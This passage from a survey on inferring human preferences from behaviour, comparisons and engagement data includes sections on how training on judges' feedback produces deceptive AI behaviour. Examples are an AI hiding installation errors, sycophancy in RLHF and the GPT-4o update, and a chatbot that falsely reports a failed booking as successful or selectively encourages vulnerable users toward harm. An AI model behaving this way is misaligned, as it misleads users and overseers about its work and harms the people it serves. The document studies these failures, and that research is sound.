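Some researchers have made the assumptions explicit by building particular kinds of mistake into the model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation and people with false beliefs.

Suppose that a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8 to a diner and a doughnut is worth 4, but she divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the start of her walk, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six:

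Café: 8 / 7 = 1.14

Doughnut: 4 / 5 = 0.8

She therefore sets off for the café. Her route passes the door of the doughnut shop, where the doughnut is worth its full 4 to her and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 8 / 3 = 2.7, so she goes in and buys a doughnut. A diner who foresaw this could take an eight-step detour to the café. At the start, the café reached that way is worth 8 / 9 = 0.89 to her, still more than the doughnut.

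Evans and colleagues wrote programs to model both diners who foresee the temptation and those who don't, and also allowed for diners who were wrong about which restaurants were open. They then used Bayes' theorem to infer a diner's preferences, beliefs, level of randomness and tendency to discount the future together. In one test, a diner ate doughnuts on two of three trips and took the long way round to the café on the other. The inferred probability that she preferred the café was 59%. A model without temptation implied that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain her trip to the café only as a random error.

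There was no true answer to compare this with, so the researchers asked 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought that she preferred the café. That majority could easily be chance. Better support comes from a test in which people wrote their own explanations for the diners' routes. The three explanations that best fitted their answers also scored highest in the system, and they included false beliefs about which shops were open.

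Armstrong and Mindermann are not surprised that this worked, because the system considered only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. They don't mean this as a criticism, since their theorem shows that some restriction is necessary. But the researchers chose the restriction, and a diner with a planner outside those six would have misled the system.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, added mistakes in planning. Their simulated person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out those steps and then plans again. She may also take a wrong step by accident or briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when she means "pear".

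In one of their puzzles, she wants a red gem behind two locked doors. She uses her only key on the first door without collecting the two other keys she could have reached, so she gets stuck at the second. People watching recognised that she wanted the red gem as soon as she opened the first door. The Boltzmann model instead lowered its probability for the red gem and rated a yellow gem, which she could still reach without a key, as more likely. The model assumes she has worked out the consequences of every move, and someone who had would not have wasted the key if she wanted the red gem.

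Across 16 such sequences, the planning model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average guesses of 18 people, higher than the alternatives. When the only mistakes were accidental steps, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model. The researchers fitted the models' settings to the same human judgments, although they checked that the advantage held across most settings. They showed that people allow for limited planning when they guess each other's goals. That makes limited planning a plausible assumption for a machine, but it doesn't show how well the method would recover the goals of real people.

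Mistakes can even make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone near a dangerous hole with rewards on the other side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An optimist mistakenly takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer what she values.

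### Learning the biases together with the rewards

Choosing a bias by hand can go badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant might then delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

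Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by learning the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. They tested it on 12 kinds of simulated people: a rational one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a version of each that also made random errors. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The system was given the simulated people's policies on 8,000 grids.

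The researchers compared two ways of learning. In the first, the system was given the true rewards on 7,000 of the grids and used them to learn the planner. It then kept the planner fixed and inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In the second, the system was given none of the rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and its reward estimates together until they reproduced what the simulated people did. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way on every grid.

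The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum reward an agent would earn if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also moved the walls of the grid and tested whether each method could predict the person's actions.

| Method | Reward earned, average over 12 kinds of people | Reward earned, rational person | Actions predicted, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
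| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation, with no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The last two rows, for the rational person, are the most striking. The method that predicted actions best earned almost none of the reward, while the method that predicted them worst earned nearly all of it. Steinhardt and Evans had written two years earlier that predicting actions is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning values, and these results illustrate both points. The low accuracy in the last row is less serious than it looks, because several moves are often equally good and the system can pick a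 different one from the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect a score as low as 2.6%. When the system only had to reproduce behaviour, it could use any combination of planner and rewards that produced that behaviour. Shah told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that the resulting rewards were basically arbitrary. The grids had about as much reward as penalty, so an agent that pursued arbitrary rewards earned about zero on average. Starting from a rational planner, which is a normative assumption, was enough to raise the score to 86.4%. This improved the score far more than any of the other changes.

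Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but they thought the loss from using an approximate neural network outweighed the gain. That was true for the rational person, with whom the exact calculation earned 98.1%. On average, though, the gain was larger, because the exact calculation assumed near-perfect rationality and earned less than 9% with a person whose only fault was random error. The learned planners were more dependable when the type of person was unknown.

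All of these people were simulated, so the researchers knew the true rewards on 7,000 grids. With real people, someone has to find tasks where it is clear what the person wants. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants the prize, two tickets are worth twice as much to her as one, because they double her chance of winning. This is an elegant way to fix a reward, but it only works if she treats probabilities correctly, which a system meant to discover people's biases can't assume. The method also assumes that she makes the same mistakes when she works for lottery tickets as when she makes career decisions.

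By the time of the interview, Shah had a higher opinion of the Boltzmann model. He said that a behaviour model mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. He still expected it to treat systematic mistakes as preferences.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to cycling may not know how unpleasant a wet ride is, and a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), asked when an observer can infer such a person's rewards from her actions alone.

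They first assumed only that, as she learns, her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing more. If she watches thrillers every night, she may like all genres equally, or she may enjoy only thrillers. She loses nothing in either case, so both possibilities fit the assumption and the record of what she watched.

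The observer can learn more if the person he watches chooses by the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards approach the true values. He counts how often she has taken each action and uses the formula in reverse to estimate the rewards, as he did for the commuter's trips. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on his average error. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root, so a hundred times as many choices reduce it to about a tenth.

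The larger supply of behaviour does help with this kind of mistake. A learner's early mistakes make up a shrinking share of her record as it grows, unlike the commuter's bus habit. The limit is loose when she rarely takes some actions, because the observer then has little evidence about them.

The result depends on her eventually finding out what is good for her. Bob may never find out if he is in denial about the risks of smoking. The observer must also know β, and when her actions affect what happens later, the method estimates Q rather than the reward. The paper is entirely theoretical and acknowledges that the Boltzmann model does not capture people's limited ability to work out the value of their options.

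### Models trained on millions of choices

Another approach is to collect so many human choices that a general model can learn the biases without anyone listing them. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this in 2021 for choices between gambles, using neural networks and thousands of different problems. Some of their networks learned how people value sums of money and how they weight probabilities. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had further trained on about ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicts what people will do in a wide range of these experiments.

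Suppose someone pays $3 for a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. A network could learn that she acts as if the chance were three in a thousand. She may be overestimating the chance, in which case an assistant should tell her the real odds. Or she may know the odds and enjoy looking forward to the draw, in which case she has made no mistake. The network's prediction is the same either way, and another ten million purchases like this one would not show which explanation is right.

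Centaur's critics object that it may predict people's answers from patterns in the data without modelling how they think. This matters a great deal to psychologists. For learning preferences, even perfect predictions would not be enough, because a Centaur that made them would amount to Christiano's table. It would predict the commuter's trips to the bus stop, but nothing in its training would lead it to label any of them as mistakes.

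Such models can still make the remaining problem smaller. They could show, for example, that a person accepts a gamble when the description mentions the chance of winning and rejects the same gamble when it mentions the chance of losing. If the wording doesn't matter to her, at least one of those choices was a mistake. Someone would still have to judge that the wording shouldn't matter and decide which choice reflects her preferences.

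Another possibility is to predict only the most trustworthy choices. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on what people choose after sufficient reflection, for instance after thinking for a long time, consulting experts or trying out the options. A good predictor of those choices would be useful even if it could not explain ordinary ones. Trusting reflection is also a normative assumption, though one that many people would accept. However, records of such choices are much scarcer, because an ordinary click log seldom shows how long anyone thought before clicking.

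## Do comparisons avoid the need for a model of the person?

Comparisons still require a model of the person. Answering a comparison question is also behaviour, and the answer depends on what the person noticed, how she understood the question and how carefully she thought. The model can often be simpler, though.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put behaviour and comparisons into one framework. They treat everything a person does that is evidence about a robot's reward as a choice from a set of options, C. She picks option c by the Boltzmann formula:

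P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ_d exp(β R(ψ(d)))

The sum is over every option d in C. The *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to something the robot could do, because the reward function scores only the robot's behaviour. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have left it running. ψ maps "off" to the robot stopping where it is and "leave it" to the robot carrying on. From her choice, the robot can infer that she would rather it stopped.

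For a comparison, C contains just the two clips on the screen and ψ leaves them unchanged, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody has a list of the options in C for a demonstration, because they include everything the person could have done instead.

Jeon and colleagues point out that this has advantages as well as risks. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, the robot learns that she wants it to stay off the rug, but it learns nothing about the destination, because both paths end there. If she demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot also learns that she wants it to reach the destination, since she could have gone anywhere. One comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a choice among a thousand known routes can provide almost ten. But the robot must guess which routes she considered, and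 a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward, as it did with the shopper and the peanuts.

### What the observer no longer has to guess

An observer who asks the commuter to compare two days specifies her options and the weather, so flat tyres and forecasts no longer matter.

She doesn't need to be good at the task either. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. The novices who crashed in Lunar Lander could probably have picked the better of two landings.

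The observer can also choose questions that separate the explanations he is considering. In the earlier example, two commuters behaved identically when the chance of rain was 50%, and he had to wait for a rare 90% forecast to tell them apart. He could instead ask each commuter to choose between a day with a dry ride in and a wet ride home, and a day taking the bus both ways. The original commuter picks the bus 95% of the time, as before. For the other commuter, both days are worth 2, so she picks the bus half the time. If he asked each of them ten times, he would expect nine or ten bus answers from the original commuter and five from the other.

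The person designing the comparisons can even cancel out some biases. If people tend to pick whichever option is on the left, he can randomise which option goes there. He has no similar way to cancel out a habit that affects behaviour data, such as walking to the bus stop.

### Do people add up rewards or look for mistakes?

The observer still has to know what people are judging. The usual formula for comparing clips assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look more at how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most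 people would probably prefer the second.

Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable outcomes:

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. When chance affects the outcome, the regret of each action is V(s) − Q(s, a), and the regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its actions.

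The two models can give very different answers. Suppose the observer asks the commuter to compare cycling to work with taking the bus, on a dry morning with a 60% chance of rain in the evening. The ride is worth 3 and the bus trip 1, so if she adds up rewards, she picks the ride 88% of the time. But her Q-values for the whole day are 1.8 for the ride and 2 for the bus, so the ride has a regret of 0.2 and the bus has none. If she judges by regret, she picks the ride only 45% of the time. An observer who assumed she was adding up rewards would then conclude that a dry ride is worth 0.2 less to her than a bus trip, when it is worth 2 more.

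In this case the comparison formula becomes the IRL formula. When two actions start from the same state, the difference in their regrets is the difference in their Q-values, which depends on her plans and beliefs about the evening. Potential shaping doesn't change regret either. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparing fragments of a day has an advantage when people add up rewards, but that advantage would therefore disappear here.

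To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

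The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Tossing a coin would give 0.69. The improvement was modest, and people remained hard to predict. The probability assigned to their actual answers, as a geometric average, was about 0.57 for the regret model and about 0.54 for the summed-reward model.

The choice of model mattered more when data was scarce. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model more often produced a policy that earned close to the maximum. With about 180 or more, both models always produced such a policy, though the regret model's usually earned slightly more. The researchers had also collected some of the data only to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, the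 summed-reward model did worse than random driving.

This was a single task, and its participants had learned the rewards in dollars beforehand. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. When people compare two answers from a language model to one question, the two models of the person make the same predictions, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them. The predictions can differ when a person judges part of a long task.

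### When a weaker model is enough

If people do judge by regret, Knox and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length can work out the best policies without knowing β or relying on the exact Boltzmann formula. It is enough that people prefer the clip with less regret more than half the time, and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

If people judge clips by summed reward, the order of their preferences may not be enough to tell whether a gamble is good. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and declining it is worth 0. People who never err will prefer a clip of a win to a clip of declining, and a clip of declining to a clip of a loss. They would give the same answers if a win were worth only 9, which would make the gamble a bad one. If people sometimes erred, an observer could work out the size of the win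 from how often they did so, but only if their mistakes followed the formula the observer assumed.

Judging clips by summed reward causes another problem in tasks that can end early. If every step has a reward of −1, the best policy is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but each step then has a reward of 1 and the best policy is never to finish. Skalse and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the observer compare a step against nothing happening.

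### Judges who see only part of what happened

All of these results assume that the judge sees everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when she doesn't, for example because an AI browses the web or runs programs in the background. They assume she forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice based on the value she expects. Ordinary RLHF ignores this belief, so it learns how good the results look to her.

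In one of their examples, an AI system installs software for a user who sees only a log. It can install the software normally, skip the installation, or install it with a command that hides any error message. An installation succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 5 to the user, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure and a 90% chance that the system skipped the installation. She therefore values an empty log at −0.6.

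| What the system does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.6 | 2.76 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

A system trained on her comparisons would learn to hide errors unless she were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. More comparisons would only give the system stronger evidence that she likes what she sees.

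Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the system looks better because the judge overestimates it more. They also describe *overjustification*, where the system gives up real value to stop her underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the state always determines what the judge sees, and no policy is both truly best and best in her eyes, then the policy that looks best to her will show at least one of these faults.

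A better model of the judge helps, but may not be enough. In four tests with simulated judges, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was ready to hide errors. We can learn only an average value for the two cases from the user's answers, so even unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of her beliefs would not let us determine the value of each case separately.

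Where no such ambiguity remains, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough mistake about her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred total reward. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results for behaviour. But her beliefs about a complicated system may be very hard to describe, and other judges will have different beliefs. Lang and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024) and Denison and colleagues (2024) as evidence that RLHF can produce deceptive behaviour when judges have limited time or an incomplete view.

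### Do judges reward flattery?

Judges can also prefer a worse answer even after reading it in full. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues had found by 2024 that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views, which suggested that comparison data was a partial cause of sycophancy.

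Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation more carefully. They also recorded whether the user's claims were valid, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They studied three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between answers online. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, in a project meant to capture diverse values. The researchers used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments in about 92% of test cases.

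| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less | Gap (more minus less) | Gap when the user's moral claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People in all three datasets slightly preferred agreement on average, often when the user was right. The worrying result is the one for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment shows the opposite tendency, so people don't always reward flattery. Whether they do seems to depend on who the judges are, what they are judging and what the developers ask them to do, but the datasets differ in too many ways to say which matters most.

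A small bias in the comparisons can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward model and then to a more sycophantic policy. Suppose that judges pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 88% of the time.

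AI judges can have similar biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores. The model inappropriately agreed about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when the instructions played them down. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

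Comparison data isn't the only cause of inappropriate agreement. In tests on 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points without further training. For the comparison data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative judges and checking, before training, whether they reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

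### What people say and what they pay

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the difference between *stated preferences* (what people say they would choose) and *revealed preferences* (what their actual choices imply). *Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 ratios of stated to actual payments from 28 studies. The median was 1.35, so in a typical case someone who said they would pay $27 would pay $20. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were extremely high, up to 25. The bias also grew with the stated amount. Their simplest model predicts a ratio close to 1 when people say $10 and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50.

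Other reviews give different averages. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by 21%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* puts the ratio at about 2, and *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* puts it at 3.2. The reviews cover different goods and use different statistics, so no single figure can correct every survey.

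Findings also differ on whether comparison questions reduce the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and also found that choice experiments reduced it. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that, for consumer goods, the overestimate was about 10 percentage points larger when prices were inferred from choices among products than when people stated them directly.

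The argument for trusting choices with real stakes is that people lose nothing by giving a careless or flattering answer to a survey. Economists can design an experiment to make honesty the best strategy. In one method, a participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy at that price. Suppose a rain jacket is worth $40 to her. She does best by saying $40, because if she says $50 she might have to buy it for $45 and lose $5, and if she says $30 she might miss the chance to buy it for $35.

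These experiments don't show that recorded behaviour is better than comparisons. Participants know their options and make one clear decision, so the experiments are more like comparisons with money at stake than like a travel card's records. Murphy and colleagues also assume that actual payments show what something is worth to people, but the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts paid real money too. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference.

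Hypothetical bias also matters less when both options cost the judge the same. Someone who reads two answers from a chat assistant pays for neither, and exaggerating the value of both equally won't change which she prefers. The bias matters more if the observer asks the commuter whether she would pay for covered bicycle parking.

He may be able to correct for it by asking how certain she is. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) found strong evidence that such questions can remove the bias completely, or even overcorrect it. Asking how much people would accept to give something up may avoid much of the problem. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers in a field experiment with jars of honey.

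### How biased can the answers be?

Biased answers can still be more useful than trips. About seven unbiased answers were as accurate as an unlimited number of the commuter's trips, because her bus habit biased the observer's estimate by −0.8. Suppose she likes to think of herself as a cyclist, and this adds 0.2 to her log-odds of choosing the bicycle when asked. By the same rough formula, the observer would need about eight answers instead of seven to match the trips. If she exaggerated by 0.8, no number of answers would be more accurate than an unlimited record of her trips.

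Comparisons therefore let the observer use a simpler model of the person, but he has to collect the answers, and there are far fewer answers than records of trips. Comparisons also work only when the person can judge the options. The commuter can say whether she prefers a dry ride to a bus trip. If he asked her to choose between two 20-year transport plans for the city, she would have to guess at most of their effects, and her answers could easily reflect what she wants less accurately than her trips do.

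## What happened when online services learned preferences from what users do?

Social media feeds and video sites are the largest test so far of whether recorded behaviour shows what people want. The companies that run them log clicks, replies and viewing time from enormous numbers of people. These logs measure *engagement*, and the companies usually interpret them with a very simple behaviour model, which assumes that if people use something, they want it.

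In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A system like this uses its predictions of behaviour as the reward. It is not IRL in the strict sense, because it doesn't infer a reward function behind the behaviour. But an IRL system would have to learn from the same logs, so the results show what kind of evidence the logs contain.

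### Watching more and enjoying it less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model with the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all of them. In the model, each user has two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a system 2 that thinks ahead. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

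Suppose that the commuter watches short videos on the bus. With probability p, a video appeals to system 1 and she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. After each video there is a probability q that she is still interested. While she is, a video is worth v to her on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Each video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. This gives:

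expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps her watching. Let v be 2, W be 1 (she has a book in her bag) and q be 0.75, so that she stays interested for four videos on average. The company then gradually makes its videos harder to put down:

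| Chance that a video keeps her watching on impulse (p) | Videos per session | Value of the session to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The company can observe the second column but not the third. It sees her sessions double in length, and then it sees her suddenly stop opening the app. She stops because system 2 expects a session to have negative value.

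The company can't detect its mistake in time from session length, because better videos lengthen sessions too. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.8, she would also watch five videos per session, but they would be worth 5 to her instead of 3. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so the mistake comes from its model of the user, not from an interest in selling advertisements.

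Impulsive appeal isn't always bad, though. If videos that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, the best p for her is 0.5, which gives her five videos worth 5 in total. But her sessions are longest when p is about 0.88, where she watches 11.5 videos and gets nothing out of them overall. A company that raised p to maximise viewing time would at first make her better off and then undo the gain.

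Other behaviour is more informative. In this model system 2 decides whether to open the app, so each visit shows that she expects to gain something from it. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses the timing of people's return visits to judge whether recommendations match their considered preferences. However, the commuter would keep returning whether sessions were worth 1 or 4. Treating system 2 as the real person is also a normative assumption that no log of her viewing could confirm.

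### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

To find out whether engagement matches what people say they want, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, without letting them see the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They showed participants both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

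Participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and participants said they felt worse about that side after reading them.

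Both differences in what people wanted are small, so this doesn't show that engagement data is worthless. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking, so by the company's measure it was clearly better than showing the latest tweets first. But users themselves found it barely better, and worse for politics. The chronological feed also uses behaviour, since it depends on whom people chose to follow. People make that choice far less often than they click or pause, but they probably think about it more.

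Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, but it contained about as much hostility towards that side as before. So a feed that gives people what they say they want could still have effects many of them would dislike. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and a person who enjoys angry tweets may not want to admit it in a survey.

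The later study *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds on X, formerly Twitter, with users' broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users filled in a survey about 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each user's feeds against the same values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

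The proposed explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with. Someone may reply to a post because it made her furious, and the ranking system counts her reply as interest. 404 Media (2026) adds that the algorithm served more of this provocative material to Democrats, for unclear reasons.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ranked posts to reduce the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Over two months, participants saw less toxic content than with engagement-based ranking and enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that they did not want the provocative posts, since a feed with fewer of them should otherwise have been less enjoyable.

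### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Chatbot users can rate an answer by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A thumbs-up is a judgment, like an answer to a comparison question, rather than recorded behaviour in the usual sense. But users volunteer these judgments while doing something else, so the operator of a popular chatbot collects them on the scale of behaviour data without paying anyone.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and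 thumbs-down data.

OpenAI only partly blames this signal. Its early assessment was that several changes, including others to memory and data freshness, had each looked good separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the effect.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points lower overall (−0.9 + 0.3). At 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.7 + 0.9). Only the weights have changed, and both signals may be useful on most other questions.

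The tests before release also relied on users. OpenAI gave the update to a small group and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to trust the users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

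Half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far such training could go wrong (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They then repeatedly trained it to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

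Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. This closely resembles the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' example. In another setting, users who were tempted by drugs or violence rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

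Real users probably would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those users while behaving well with the rest, a problem that an average over all users would hardly reveal. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the problem only slightly. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

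These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. In some settings, the simulated users were designed to be easy to exploit. In the 2% experiment, the background information about the vulnerable users also included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than real people might be.

### Learning from complaints and corrections

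Users also reveal what they think of an answer in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of users' messages were further attempts at the same request that included some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise. A complaint that an answer is too long is much more specific than a click, and the log also contains the answer itself.

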